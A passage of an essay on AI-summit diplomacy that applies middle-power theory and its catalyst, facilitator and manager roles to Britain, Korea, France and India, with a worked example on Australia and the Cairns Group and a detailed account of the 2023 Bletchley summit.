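# Catalyst, facilitator and manager: the roles of Britain, Korea, France and India in the AI summits

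## Middle powers, niche diplomacy and the AI summits

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence, each hosted by a national government that invites other governments, AI companies and researchers. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in 2025 and India in New Delhi in 2026. Each host could decide who attended its summit and what they discussed, even though none of the four can impose an AI policy on the United States or China, whose companies build most of the strongest AI systems.

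Foreign-policy scholars have long called states in roughly this position middle powers. In *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), the political scientists Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal examined how Australia and Canada led on issues where they could not dictate to others. They distinguished three roles: a catalyst starts an initiative, a facilitator sets its agenda and assembles partners, and a manager builds the institutions that carry the work on. These roles can be used to compare what Britain, Korea, France and India each contributed to the summits, but they rest on a particular view of what a middle power is, and scholars still disagree about the definition.

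### What makes a state a middle power

Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, defines middle powers in *Middle Power Diplomacy* (2019) as states that lack the economic or military strength to impose their preferences on anyone else, but have enough capability, credibility and motivation to make an impact. Few would dispute this definition, but it is harder to say which states meet it. In *Middle powers*, Struye de Swielande counts four schools of thought, which look respectively at function, capabilities, norms and behaviour, and finds no common definition among them.

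Middle powers are hard to identify by ranking states by size, because the middle of the list depends on what is measured. Evans (2011) pointed out in *Middle Power Diplomacy*, a lecture given in Chile, that Australia then ranked 50th in the world by population and 13th by GDP, while Norway ranked 117th by population and second by GDP per head. Where the middle group begins and ends is also a matter of judgement. Lists from the 1980s tended to include Britain and France among the middle powers, whereas Evans would have placed both of them, and India, in the group above.

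More recent definitions by position define middle powers relative to the two largest powers. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the category could in principle cover most G20 members other than the United States and China. The middle powers project at Harvard's Belfer Center uses criteria beyond rank. It looks for countries that have placed themselves between Washington and Beijing without a full formal commitment to either, and that have economic weight in their region and a stake in a range of global issues.

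Even a good ranking would miss whether a government chooses to use its country's resources for middle power diplomacy. Korea had the resources well before its governments made that choice. Its economy has ranked between 11th and 15th in the world since 2002, and *Middle Power Diplomacy as Attractive Statecraft* dates its arrival as an economic middle power to the mid-1990s. For years afterwards, Korean diplomacy mostly concerned North Korea and the large states nearby. Officials and experts in Seoul began to debate "middle power diplomacy" in earnest only after President Lee Myung-bak took office in 2008. His government later hosted a G20 summit and the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit.

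Other writers focus on values, and their standard phrase is "good international citizenship". For Evans, this means a belief in working with others on problems that no country can solve alone. He stresses that this serves a state's own interests and isn't charity, because a state that helps with a neighbour's problem can expect help with its own later, and a reputation for principle can also benefit it commercially and politically.

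Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, argues that middle powers gain from a stable world order, so their mediation and generous aid help to preserve arrangements that already favour them. He does not count states that depart from the dominant order, including India, as middle powers. Efstathopoulos (2018), in *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model*, objects to altruism as a criterion because states often behave well to gain status and because the usual idea of good behaviour comes from Western liberalism. A government in the global South might think it better citizenship to defend sovereignty and demand more seats for poorer countries. This objection is serious for a comparison that includes India, because a test built on Western liberal values would count against the Indian summit before anyone had looked at what India did there.

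Cooper, Higgott and Nossal knew of these difficulties and chose to identify middle powers by their behaviour. They argue that a state's size, wealth and position shape its foreign policy but do not determine it, and that governments make policy deliberately in particular settings. Jordaan gives more weight to economic structure, but he concedes that states with very similar features often have different foreign policies and that any explanation of this has to leave room for choice. According to the 1993 book, middle powers tend to seek multilateral solutions, accept compromise in disputes and let some idea of good citizenship guide their diplomacy. Efstathopoulos, summarising the book, adds that they concentrate their effort on a few areas, lead through ideas and bargaining skill, and build coalitions with like-minded states.

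This definition has a well-known flaw. It defines middle powers as the states that practise middle-power diplomacy, and middle-power diplomacy as whatever middle powers practise, so it can't identify which states are middle powers. Evans calls the argument "essentially circular" and gives the example of John Howard's government in Australia, which dropped both the activism and the language of middle-power diplomacy while in office from 1996 to 2007. The definition would imply that Australia stopped being a middle power in 1996 and became one again in 2007.

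The model has a further weakness. Higgott (2026), who co-wrote the book, now admits that middle powers were never as internationalist as it suggested and that plenty of other states also seek compromise. Efstathopoulos wants to keep the behavioural approach but require states to show influence over outcomes, as well as a preference for multilateral meetings, to count as middle powers.

Evans's simpler solution is to give up on an agreed list of middle powers and keep the description of a kind of diplomacy, open to any state that cannot force its preferences on others. One can then ask whether Korea assembled a coalition, or whether France set an agenda, without first proving that either is a middle power. The circularity does little to weaken such questions about what a government did, though it remains a problem for anyone compiling a list of middle powers.

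### Niche diplomacy

A state that cannot dictate to others usually also lacks the resources to be active on every issue. Niche diplomacy means concentrating limited diplomatic resources on a few issues where a state can make a difference. Evans regards it as partly good tactics and partly necessity, since a foreign ministry has only so many embassies and officials. It also takes persistence. He attributes much of the impact of Australia's peace plan for Cambodia to ministers and officials pushing it over a long period.

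People often associate niche diplomacy with very small countries. Alan Henrikson, a scholar of diplomacy whom Efstathopoulos quotes, thinks that countries of some size have developed it further, because they can play a notable part in world affairs but lack the strength to impose solutions. Great powers can also dominate a niche, but they don't have to choose one.

It is hard to establish who coined the phrase "niche diplomacy". Evans practised it as foreign minister, and in 1991 he and Bruce Grant published a book on Australia's foreign relations. Cooper's *Niche Diplomacy* (1997), which established the idea in the scholarly literature, cites that book in the notes to its opening chapter. The next two notes cite a biologist's study of the niche in evolution and a handbook of niche marketing, which suggests where the metaphor came from. Evans refers readers of his 2011 lecture to Cooper's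 volume and a later essay by Henrikson, and Higgott credits the phrase to Cooper. Probably the Australian practice came first and Cooper's volume turned it into a term of art.

Cooper accepted that the great powers might still be the most important source of initiative in the 1990s. But he argued that secondary powers had gained some room to manoeuvre on individual issues, and that scholars who studied only the most powerful states would miss this.

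According to *Middle Power Diplomacy as Attractive Statecraft*, *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993) attributes the new openings for middle powers around the end of the Cold War to three changes in the international system. American resources had declined relative to the problems they had to meet, which left room for others. The international agenda had moved from military security towards economics, the environment and human rights, where an expert delegation can matter more than an army. And domestic politics had become entangled with foreign policy. Evans remembers the period as one of "new fluidity", in which Australia helped to bring about a ban on mining in the Antarctic, a United Nations plan for Cambodia and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Cairns Group, a trade coalition of farm-exporting countries that has its own chapter in the 1993 book, is another example.

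Being a lesser power is sometimes an advantage. Evans argues that the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum would have struggled if either the United States or Japan had proposed it, since each might have suspected the other's motives and smaller countries might have suspected both. On chemical weapons, he says, the United States itself acknowledged that it needed someone else to take the lead. Evans took part in both efforts and is describing his own successes, so his account warrants some caution. Still, it is plausible that a proposal causes less alarm when it comes from a state that cannot enforce it.

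He also lists what such diplomacy needs to succeed. There has to be a real opportunity, with others ready to take up the idea. The state needs the physical capacity to follow through, enough imagination to see a way past an impasse, and credibility. To be credible, it must not seem to be acting for a larger ally, and it must practise at home what it recommends abroad.

Conditions have changed since the 1990s. Higgott thinks that the attacks of September 2001 narrowed the space for negotiation and compromise, and that middle powers lost much of their influence as a result. He sees new room for states to act in the looser order of the 2020s, but by hedging between Washington and Beijing one issue at a time. He also thinks the United States now has little patience with well-meaning allies who offer alternative policies. AI only partly fits the setting for which the theory was developed. Much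 of the subject is technical, which favours states with expertise, but the two largest powers also compete over it, which brings it closer to the security politics that the 1990s seemed to offer an escape from.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that the summits had found a "niche" among the broader efforts of the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations, because no other forum was devoted specifically to the most capable AI systems. The gap it describes is the kind that states practising niche diplomacy are supposed to look for. The paper is a policy memo by people who want the series to continue, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it.

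### Catalyst, facilitator and manager

The three roles describe what a state can do about an issue once it has chosen one. The wording below follows *Middle Power Diplomacy as Attractive Statecraft*, which restates the 1993 book.

A catalyst triggers an initiative with its intellectual and political energy, and takes the lead in gathering followers for it. A government that publishes a good proposal but wins no followers is not a catalyst, and neither is one that joins early and with enthusiasm an initiative others started.

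A facilitator sets the agenda on a particular issue and works with others to build a coalition. Setting the agenda means deciding which questions a meeting takes up and, often, the terms in which participants discuss them. Kim (2021), in *A Principled Middle Power Diplomacy Approach for South Korea*, describes the facilitator's role more practically as hosting regional or global meetings.

A manager builds institutions, which may be formal organisations, informal conventions and norms, or regimes (sets of rules that states expect one another to follow on some subject). For a summit, "institutions" can reasonably include a standing work programme, a regular scientific report or an arrangement for checking whether participants kept their promises. Evans recounts that Australia and Canada did this kind of work after 1945, when they helped to build the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization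 and to strengthen the GATT, the postwar trade agreement.

All three roles require what the political scientist Oran Young called entrepreneurial leadership, the skill of inventing arrangements that others might accept and then brokering between their interests until they do. A state can play these roles without paying for everything or acting from noble motives. Some material power helps, because other governments tend not to listen to a country they consider weak, but Malta, a very small state, started the movement for international governance of the seas.

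Agenda-setting is part of the facilitator's role. A state that proposes a new meeting nearly always writes the first agenda too, so observers mistakenly treat the two as a single act and credit the founder with both. Later summaries of the theory also blur the roles. Efstathopoulos, citing the same pages of the 1993 book, refers to catalysts, facilitators and bridge-builders "in regime formation and management", which makes management look more like a field of activity than a role. Kim recommends that Korea strengthen its roles "as a facilitator and agenda-setter", as though these were separate roles.

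The distinction between catalyst and facilitator begins to matter at the second meeting, when the initiative already exists but a new host can still change what it is about. If agenda-setting were part of the catalyst's role, every host that changed the subject would count as a founder, and "catalyst" would no longer identify the host that started the initiative. Assigning agenda-setting to the facilitator allows for a founding host that played both roles and a later host that had great influence without starting anything.

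The catalyst and facilitator roles also overlap, because gathering followers can look much like building a coalition. A workable distinction, though not one made in the definitions, is that followers adopt an idea the catalyst already holds, whereas coalition members have interests of their own and the facilitator has to find terms that suit enough of them.

The roles can also pass from one state to another, as happened with the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries must not stand by during genocide and mass atrocities. By Evans's account, Canada set up the international commission that developed the idea in 2000 and led the campaign that ended with its adoption by the UN General Assembly in 2005. A new Canadian government then lost interest. The Netherlands, Belgium, Australia, Rwanda and Ghana took over the leadership, and a "Group of Friends" in New York kept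 the coalition together. In the terms of the 1993 book, Canada had been the catalyst and for some years also a facilitator, and the idea survived Canada's loss of interest because other countries were willing to take over as facilitators.

### The four summits

Each AI summit has had a different host. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, described the series as improvised. It had no formal structure and relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments. They wrote about "advanced AI", also commonly called "frontier AI", meaning systems that match or exceed the most powerful of the day. The early results they listed included a declaration by governments, voluntary pledges by AI companies and an international scientific report on the risks.

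Countries have sometimes shared the work of hosting. Britain helped host the Seoul meeting six months after its own, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting the next one. A fifth summit is due in Geneva in June 2027.

| Summit | Date | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Britain | – | Bletchley Declaration |
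| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | South Korea | Britain (co-host) | Seoul Declaration, with the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | France | India (co-chair) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | – | New Delhi Declaration |

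## Deciding whether a state played a role

Governments that host a summit nearly always describe it as leadership, so a comparison of four hosts can't rest on their own accounts. The comparison has three steps: deciding whether the state counts as a middle power, checking what it did against each of the three roles, and grading how far it got in each. The method is tried first on Australia's leadership of the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm exporters formed in 1986. The trade talks that the group tried to influence ended in a treaty in 1994, so their results are known, unlike those of the AI summits.

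### Which hosts qualify as middle powers

Korea fits the term "middle power" most easily. Jeong (2025), in *Rethinking Middle Power as Identity*, dates the term's official use to 2013, when President Park Geun-hye's foreign minister, Yun Byung-se, described the country as a "regime designer, good coordinator, and bridge". The government that hosted the Seoul summit in 2024 preferred the phrase "Global Pivotal State", which Jeong regards as an extension of the same identity. However, Robertson and Carr, whose 2023 article Jeong answers, argue that the idea of a middle power no longer matches what Korea, Canada or Australia do, and that scholars should treat it as a historical concept.

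Britain and France are harder to classify as middle powers. Both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, with a veto. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, expects that either might resist the label because it was once a great power. Jordaan seems to exclude them, since he describes Europe's middle powers as having small populations and economies compared with the European members of the G7. Higgott thinks the analyst Cliff Kupchan acted "somewhat cavalierly" in counting France and Germany as middle powers.

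Both countries have nevertheless practised this kind of diplomacy. Geoff Raby, a former Australian ambassador to China, names Britain, Australia, Canada and the Scandinavian countries as states that put it at the centre of their foreign policy (Raby (2026), in *The return of great power relations*). For France, Patrick cites the coalition it launched with Costa Rica in January 2021 to protect at least 30 per cent of the earth's land and sea. Less than two years later, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity endorsed the target. France's Security Council veto gave it no special power in those talks.

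Jordaan excludes India as a "non-Western nuclear power", along with China and Pakistan. This exclusion depends heavily on the word "non-Western", because Britain and France also have nuclear weapons and he does not exclude them for it. Other scholars disagree. Efstathopoulos notes that India, with Brazil and South Africa, has been closely associated with the concept for two decades, and Kupchan's list of "swing states", which Higgott repeats, includes both India and Korea. According to Patrick, India's own government aims higher and believes the country will inevitably become a great power.

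The behavioural approach responds to all these doubts by looking at what a state does. In a passage that Efstathopoulos quotes, Cooper wrote in 1997 that the category "stands or falls" on whether its members engage in "some distinctive form of activity", whatever they call themselves. Efstathopoulos adds that many states with great-power ambitions in practice follow a middle-power foreign policy, while some self-declared middle powers fail to. On this view, India can still count as a middle power despite its ambitions, and Korea needs more than its official vocabulary to count as one. Clingendael's *a balancing act* repeats an old description of the middle power as "a role in search of an actor". The behavioural approach takes this almost literally, defining the role first and then looking for states that play it.

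This approach is open to the charge of circularity. Jordaan reports a fuller version of the charge from David Black, a Canadian scholar, who argues that researchers identify middle powers by their foreign policy, find features these states share, and then use those features to explain the foreign policy. Suppose someone calls Norway and Sweden middle powers because they mediate in conflicts, notices that both are rich social democracies, and concludes that rich social democracies tend to mediate. The sample excluded any rich social democracy that didn't mediate, so it couldn't have contradicted the conclusion.

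Efstathopoulos collects three replies to the charge of circularity. One is that a definition should cover a state's diplomatic abilities and the limits on its choices, as well as its activities. Another treats the middle power as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model against which one can measure any state, Western or not. He also argues that expectations of middle powers have changed remarkably little since the Second World War, but this is a weak reply because a circular definition can also stay the same for decades. The ideal type is a better reply because, unlike a circular argument, it can fail to fit a case. Cooper, Higgott and Nossal studied Australia and Canada, neither of which has hosted an AI summit, so their account of a catalyst might not fit Britain or India.

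Higgott argues that the classic model was "always overstated and is now outdated". Among his examples is India, which sides with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean but resists American tariffs and buys Russian oil. If he is right, good citizenship can't be a requirement for being a middle power, and it makes more sense to judge whether a country qualifies on each issue than across its whole foreign policy.

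For AI, two conditions seem enough. The state must lack the means to impose an outcome on the United States and China, and it must act on its own account. All four hosts meet the first condition. The second comes from Evans, who thinks a credible middle power must be "nobody's deputy sheriff", a phrase that Patrick borrows. This condition matters most for close American allies. If officials in Washington had written the agenda for a summit in London or Seoul, the host would have provided only the venue and the guest list, and any leadership would have been American.

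The dispute over Britain and France still matters in one respect. Both can draw on diplomatic networks and established access from their time as great powers, and most middle powers have nothing comparable. A British success is therefore weaker evidence than a Korean one of what an ordinary middle power could do.

### Testing for each role

The tests below are inferences from the 1993 definitions, and another reader of the book might well draw the lines elsewhere. Recent work on middle powers and AI has used other frameworks. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states" caught up in the rivalry between the United States and China. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper from June 2026, compares the policy positions and diplomatic practices of Britain and Korea, and attributes the differences to domestic preferences and to how each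 hedges between the major powers. These frameworks help explain why a government took its position, but the three roles are better suited to working out what it contributed to a joint undertaking.

To count as a **catalyst**, a state must have acted first, spent resources on the initiative, and won followers who would not otherwise have acted. Dates usually settle who acted first. Resources include money and the time of ministers and officials.

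The part about followers is difficult because it depends on what they would have done without the state. Efstathopoulos holds that a middle power's leadership should be "indispensable", meaning that certain coalitions could not have formed without it. Hardly any state could prove this, since someone else might have stepped in a few years later. A more workable standard is whether the followers would have done much the same at about the same time. Evidence can include plans they already had, rival proposals at the time, and earlier attempts that failed for lack of a sponsor. If a similar meeting was already being prepared, the state that held one first deserves only modest credit.

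Publicity is poor evidence of any of this. Jordaan notes that the 1993 book placed initiatives on a scale from "routine" to "heroic", and he finds that newer middle powers often choose the heroic kind because it raises their profile abroad and wins approval at home. His main example is Nelson Mandela, who tried to mediate in the Palestinian conflict, the Lockerbie affair, Northern Ireland and other disputes, mostly without success. A summit of world leaders is near the heroic end of the scale, so it is likely to attract attention whatever role its host played.

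To count as a **facilitator**, a state must have set priorities and brought in parties who disagreed with it or with each other. A host gets some control over the agenda just by hosting. Chetty (2000), in *A New Role for the Non-Aligned Movement in a Post-Cold War Era*, cites a scheme in which issues reach the global agenda through expert knowledge, channels of communication, positions inside institutions and diplomatic custom. Chairing a meeting is one such position. The test is therefore whether the host changed the priorities, which one can often see by comparing a summit's programme with the previous one, or early drafts of a declaration with the final text.

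A host's success in bringing in opponents is also easy to overstate. Two rivals may attend the same meeting and concede nothing, and almost any state will sign a sufficiently vague declaration. An assessment should record what each side gave up and what the host removed to get the signatures. Efstathopoulos would go further and require a middle power to hold out against the great powers and secure some of its central demands. This is too strict as a minimum condition, because a facilitator might do useful work on an issue to which the great powers are indifferent. But it identifies the most telling moment to examine, when a great power objects to one of the host's priorities and the host has to decide whether to keep it.

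A state counts as a **manager** only if something with staff, money or a mandate survives its year as host. Chetty, paraphrasing the 1993 book, describes the role as setting up a division of labour and ways of monitoring participants, "possibly" with a secretariat, as well as settling disputes and building trust. Since the secretariat is optional, a small programme of work can qualify without one.

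Staff and money are stronger evidence than a mandate, because funded staff tend to carry on until someone stops them, whereas a mandate on paper lapses if the next host ignores it. A host that sets up a national agency has acted as a manager of the international effort only so far as other countries use the agency's work or build counterparts that cooperate with it.

### When hosting is only hosting

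Raby writes that middle powers have claimed to be architects of the international system when they mostly drafted texts, hosted meetings and carried out decisions the great powers had already settled between them. In his view, their real contribution is legitimacy. Great powers want middle powers to join their institutions because a wide membership makes an institution look less like a tool of its founders, and middle powers join early to gain some say in how it develops.

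The charge is awkward for anyone studying summits, because most of what a summit host visibly does is hold meetings and draft language. Raby allows exceptions, and one of them suggests how to recognise others. Two middle powers, Australia and Korea, created the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and set its terms, and the great powers later chose to join on those terms. If the great powers instead agree privately and a middle power announces the result, the middle power has only provided a service.

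Still, drafting can matter more than Raby suggests. The political scientist Oran Young, whom Chetty cites, observed that governments negotiating new rules often work behind a "veil of uncertainty", unable to tell how an agreement will affect their interests over time. The first workable draft may then settle a point before anyone knows whom it favours. This plausibly applies to AI, because governments disagree about what the systems will be able to do in five years. So a host should get credit for drafting only when its wording introduced a commitment or distinction that others then kept.

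### Grading the result

Each state receives one of four grades for each role: not attempted, attempted, achieved, or achieved in a way that lasted.

| Grade | Catalyst | Facilitator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | Joined what others had begun | Kept the agenda and guest list it inherited | Left nothing to carry on |
| Attempted | Proposed and paid for an initiative, but attracted only states already moving | Proposed priorities or courted opponents, without agreement | Announced a body or programme that lapsed with the host's year |
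| Achieved | Won followers who would otherwise have stayed out or moved much later | Got parties with real differences to accept its priorities | Left something with staff, money or a mandate that went on working |
| Lasting | The initiative continues without its founder's efforts | The priorities still shape meetings that other states run | The body outlives its founder's support |

A government may do everything sensible and still fail because a great power has lost interest, so describing a role as "attempted" is not a criticism of the government. According to Chetty, the 1993 book itself cautions that middle powers' influence varies with the issue, the institution and how open other states are to their proposals. Judging the attempt separately from the achievement takes these circumstances into account and shows which part of the result the host could control.

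The top grade depends partly on how much time has passed. Canada would earn it as a catalyst for the responsibility to protect, because other countries took up the leadership when Canada lost interest. A state can't have earned it by October 2026 for a summit held that February, however well the summit went.

A government's own account of its summit can show that it attempted a role, since stating an aim is part of an attempt, but it can't show much more. Efstathopoulos draws on a distinction between a state's role identity, which is how it sees itself, and its role performance, which is what its foreign policy does. Yun's "regime designer" is a role identity. For the higher grades, the best evidence is testimony from participants who had no reason to flatter the host, followed by documents that predate the event.

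These grades are stricter in one respect than Efstathopoulos would want. He accepts that leadership can count even when it fails to achieve its aims, if it adds to the state's standing. That is reasonable when studying a country's rise over many years, but nearly every summit host gains some prestige just by hosting, so by that standard almost no host could fail.

### A trial run: Australia and the Cairns Group

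Before the 1980s, farm trade had largely escaped the rules governing trade in manufactured goods. In the Kennedy and Tokyo rounds of GATT negotiations, the United States gave way to the Europeans and postponed agricultural reform in exchange for concessions on industrial products. By the 1980s the United States and the European Community were in open conflict over farm trade. As Chetty describes, the conflict unsettled world markets and hurt poorer countries that depended on farm exports; it also hurt Australian farmers.

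In August 1986 Australia brought together ministers from fourteen exporting countries in Cairns, Queensland. Besides Australia, these were Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Fiji, Hungary, Indonesia, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Thailand and Uruguay. The ministers issued a joint declaration on 26 August, a few weeks before the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations opened in Punta del Este.

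Australia clearly qualifies. It is on almost every list of middle powers, and it could not force Washington or Brussels to cut a subsidy. Although it was an American ally, it was plainly not acting on Washington's behalf, since American subsidies were among its grievances.

As a catalyst, Australia did well on timing and resources. It hosted the founding meeting and led the group from then on. The government had also begun collecting evidence years before the coalition existed. *Middle power leadership and coalition building* (Higgott and Cooper, 1990) cites official Australian studies of Japanese farm policy from 1981 and European farm policy from 1985.

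It is less clear whether the followers would have moved anyway. Every member of the Cairns Group was losing money to other countries' subsidies and had its own reasons to complain. The United States also wanted farm trade in the talks, and in July 1987 it put forward its own plan before the group did. Even without Australia, agriculture would probably have reached the agenda, but it is harder to imagine rich and poor exporters from several continents forming a standing alliance. Higgott and Cooper call the group "atypical" because it crossed regions and existed for a single issue. Australia was therefore the catalyst for the coalition, but it has a much weaker claim to have started the push for farm reform.

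The facilitator test requires disagreement, and there was plenty within the group. Canada wanted freer trade in what it exported but subsidised and protected some of its own farmers. It submitted a separate proposal in October 1987, and that December the Australian press accused it of breaking with the group over subsidies. By July 1988 there were reports that it might leave. Developing countries also caused strain because they doubted that they should have to make the same reforms as rich ones. The group's July 1988 proposal exempted them from contributing to the first steps. Canada stayed, and in November 1989 ministers meeting in Chiang Mai, Thailand, agreed on a comprehensive proposal for reform.

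*The Cairns Group*, a chapter in the history *Australia and the Global Trade System* (2001), describes the coalition as loose and informal at first, with "sometimes fraught" relations among its members. Australian officials also fought among themselves over what position to take. Yet the chapter concludes that no coalition in multilateral trade talks had ever been so cohesive and effective. It credits the group with working throughout the round to stop the United States from giving in to the Europeans a third time, and Australia with acting as a go-between for the two.

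There is good evidence that the group's presence changed the course of the talks. At a ministerial meeting in Montreal in December 1988, its Latin American members refused to accept agreements on other subjects without one on agriculture, and negotiators could not complete the mid-term package until April 1989. This comes close to meeting Efstathopoulos's strict standard, that the absence of middle powers would affect how an institution works. But the refusal was a Latin American decision, and Australia should not get credit for everything that members of its coalition did.

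The last stage of the talks looks more like Raby's description. In November 1992, at Blair House in Washington, American and European negotiators settled the main dispute over farm subsidies between themselves. Ministers signed the Agreement on Agriculture in Marrakesh in April 1994, with the rest of the Uruguay Round. It required rich countries to turn import quotas into tariffs, cut farm tariffs by an average of 36 per cent over six years, and reduce spending on export subsidies by the same proportion. These were real obligations in a field that had had few, though they fell well short of the free trade the Cairns Group wanted. Raby still credits Australia with leading the campaign to bring agriculture into the trade rules.

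How much the Cairns Group contributed to the result remains uncertain. Higgott and Cooper, writing four years before the round ended, noted that two recent works on the negotiations had mentioned the group only in passing. They wrote their study to correct this, "even at the risk of overstating" the group's part. Both went on to write the 1993 book, which has a chapter on the group. The case therefore helped shape the theory, so citing it as proof of the theory would be circular. It can still show how the tests work and where their results are unclear.

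On balance, Australia earns the top grade as a facilitator. The Agreement on Agriculture committed its members to further farm negotiations, which began in 2000. The World Trade Organization, the GATT's successor, has kept the issue on its agenda ever since, though Australia does not run those meetings.

Australia's grade as a manager is "achieved". The Cairns Group still meets, with Australia in the chair, although the negotiations it was set up for have ended. But because Australia has always been in charge, nobody knows whether the group could survive without it. That doubt also keeps Australia's grade as a catalyst at "achieved". The WTO's Committee on Agriculture, which monitors whether countries keep their farm commitments, is a sturdier institution with a permanent secretariat. It resulted from the overall agreement, so Australia can claim only part of the credit.

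None of these grades measures whether the cause was a good one, and a state can play all three roles skilfully in support of a policy that leaves others worse off. Jordaan complains that studies of the Cairns Group take its free-trade principles for granted and ignore the unequal power relations behind them. Poor countries that imported food had reason to worry about reforms likely to raise its price, and Higgott and Cooper acknowledge the division between these countries and the developing countries that exported food.

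## Starting an initiative: Britain and the Bletchley summit

Britain's claim to have been the catalyst for the AI summits rests on about five months in 2023, from 7 June, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit, to 2 November, when it closed. The fullest account of what British officials intended is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the record of a parliamentary hearing six days after the summit. MPs questioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department. Both men were defending their own work, but the sceptical MPs drew some useful admissions from them.

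### From proposal to summit

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global meeting in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI, but no such meeting took place (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). As late as March 2023, Sunak's ministers thought it "premature" to regulate the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed the danger that AI might pose to human survival, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, which he announced within weeks.

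Britain therefore didn't invent the idea, which had been encouraged by some of the companies whose models it would soon ask to test, but its government provided the political drive. The government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release that coincided with Sunak's visit to President Biden in Washington. It argued that Britain was well placed to host because its AI industry ranked third in the world and because it could act faster outside the European Union. It gave no venue and no date beyond "this autumn". In late August it named the venue as Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, and it began formal talks with other countries only in early September.

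The government already had a small AI team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to help Britain build and adopt large AI models. After the announcement, Sunak shifted its focus to safety. Its new chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had publicly warned against a race to build ever more general AI. His hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government when AI companies paid so much more, as Computer Weekly reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. By 30 October, the research team had tripled and had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI, according to Hogarth (2023).

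The team's researchers opened each of the first day's roundtables by presenting early findings. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian conceded that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. Even so, few governments in 2023 could have presented their own technical evidence to ministers and company executives, and this gave Britain some standing on the subject beyond its role as host.

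The summit cost £27.7 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. Together with the taskforce and the time of the prime minister and his officials, this easily meets the test of spending resources. The June press release also mentioned £900 million for computing, but including it in the summit's cost would be misleading because that money was for British research capacity.

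### A narrow subject

In September the government decided that the summit would focus on two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over advanced systems. Bias, misinformation and mass automation were largely left out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, explained that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments were already working on those problems and that the summit should not duplicate their efforts.

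This was an almost textbook case of niche diplomacy. Velasco and colleagues argue more generally that a clear scope attracts participants and makes progress easier, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They also accept that a summit confined to the safety of advanced AI can seem too focused on what might go wrong.

Critics called for a broader agenda weeks before the summit opened, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and thought the summit a success. But he raised a deeper objection in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He recalled that governments had prepared, in good faith, for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while paying too little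 attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data every day. He feared that talk of human extinction could similarly divert effort from present harms.

Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. He expected companies to release much more powerful models in 2024, after spending 10 to 100 times as much on them as on their predecessors, so the dangers might be only months away. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the risks were distant, but it doesn't address Martin's point, which was about whether they deserved more attention than harms already under way.

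In practice the organisers relaxed the boundary. They gave one roundtable to the effects of AI on society, and Clifford told MPs that bias counted as a safety risk. But the emphasis remained on safety. A government witness later told the UK Parliament that so much effort had gone into the summit and the taskforce that ministers had found it hard to talk as much about innovation.

### Inviting China

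Some members of Sunak's party opposed inviting China. Martin, who favoured an invitation, thought concerns about the Chinese government's use of surveillance technology were entirely legitimate. An invitation also risked embarrassment, because British officials did not know whether Beijing would accept. But Sunak's team believed that an agreement without China would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Martin added that leaving China out would not slow its development of AI.

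China attended the summit and signed its declaration. Its delegate, Wu, told the meeting that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size, according to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (Radanliev and Santos, 2023). But Britain had limited China's invitation. On the second day, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all the countries present, including China. Sunak chaired a separate session on testing AI models, open only to companies, a few civil society groups and "like-minded" governments.

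When an MP asked whether China had refused to join the testing plan, Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement and that Britain had always intended to hold a smaller session. He said China was left out because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and because governments would not carry out intrusive security tests with a country that was not a security partner. The second reason is stronger because, as the MP pointed out, markets can change.

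The invitation thus brought China into the discussions but not into joint testing. That would be a modest result for a facilitator, but for a catalyst it matters more that the Chinese government chose to join an initiative another state had started.

### Companies at the table

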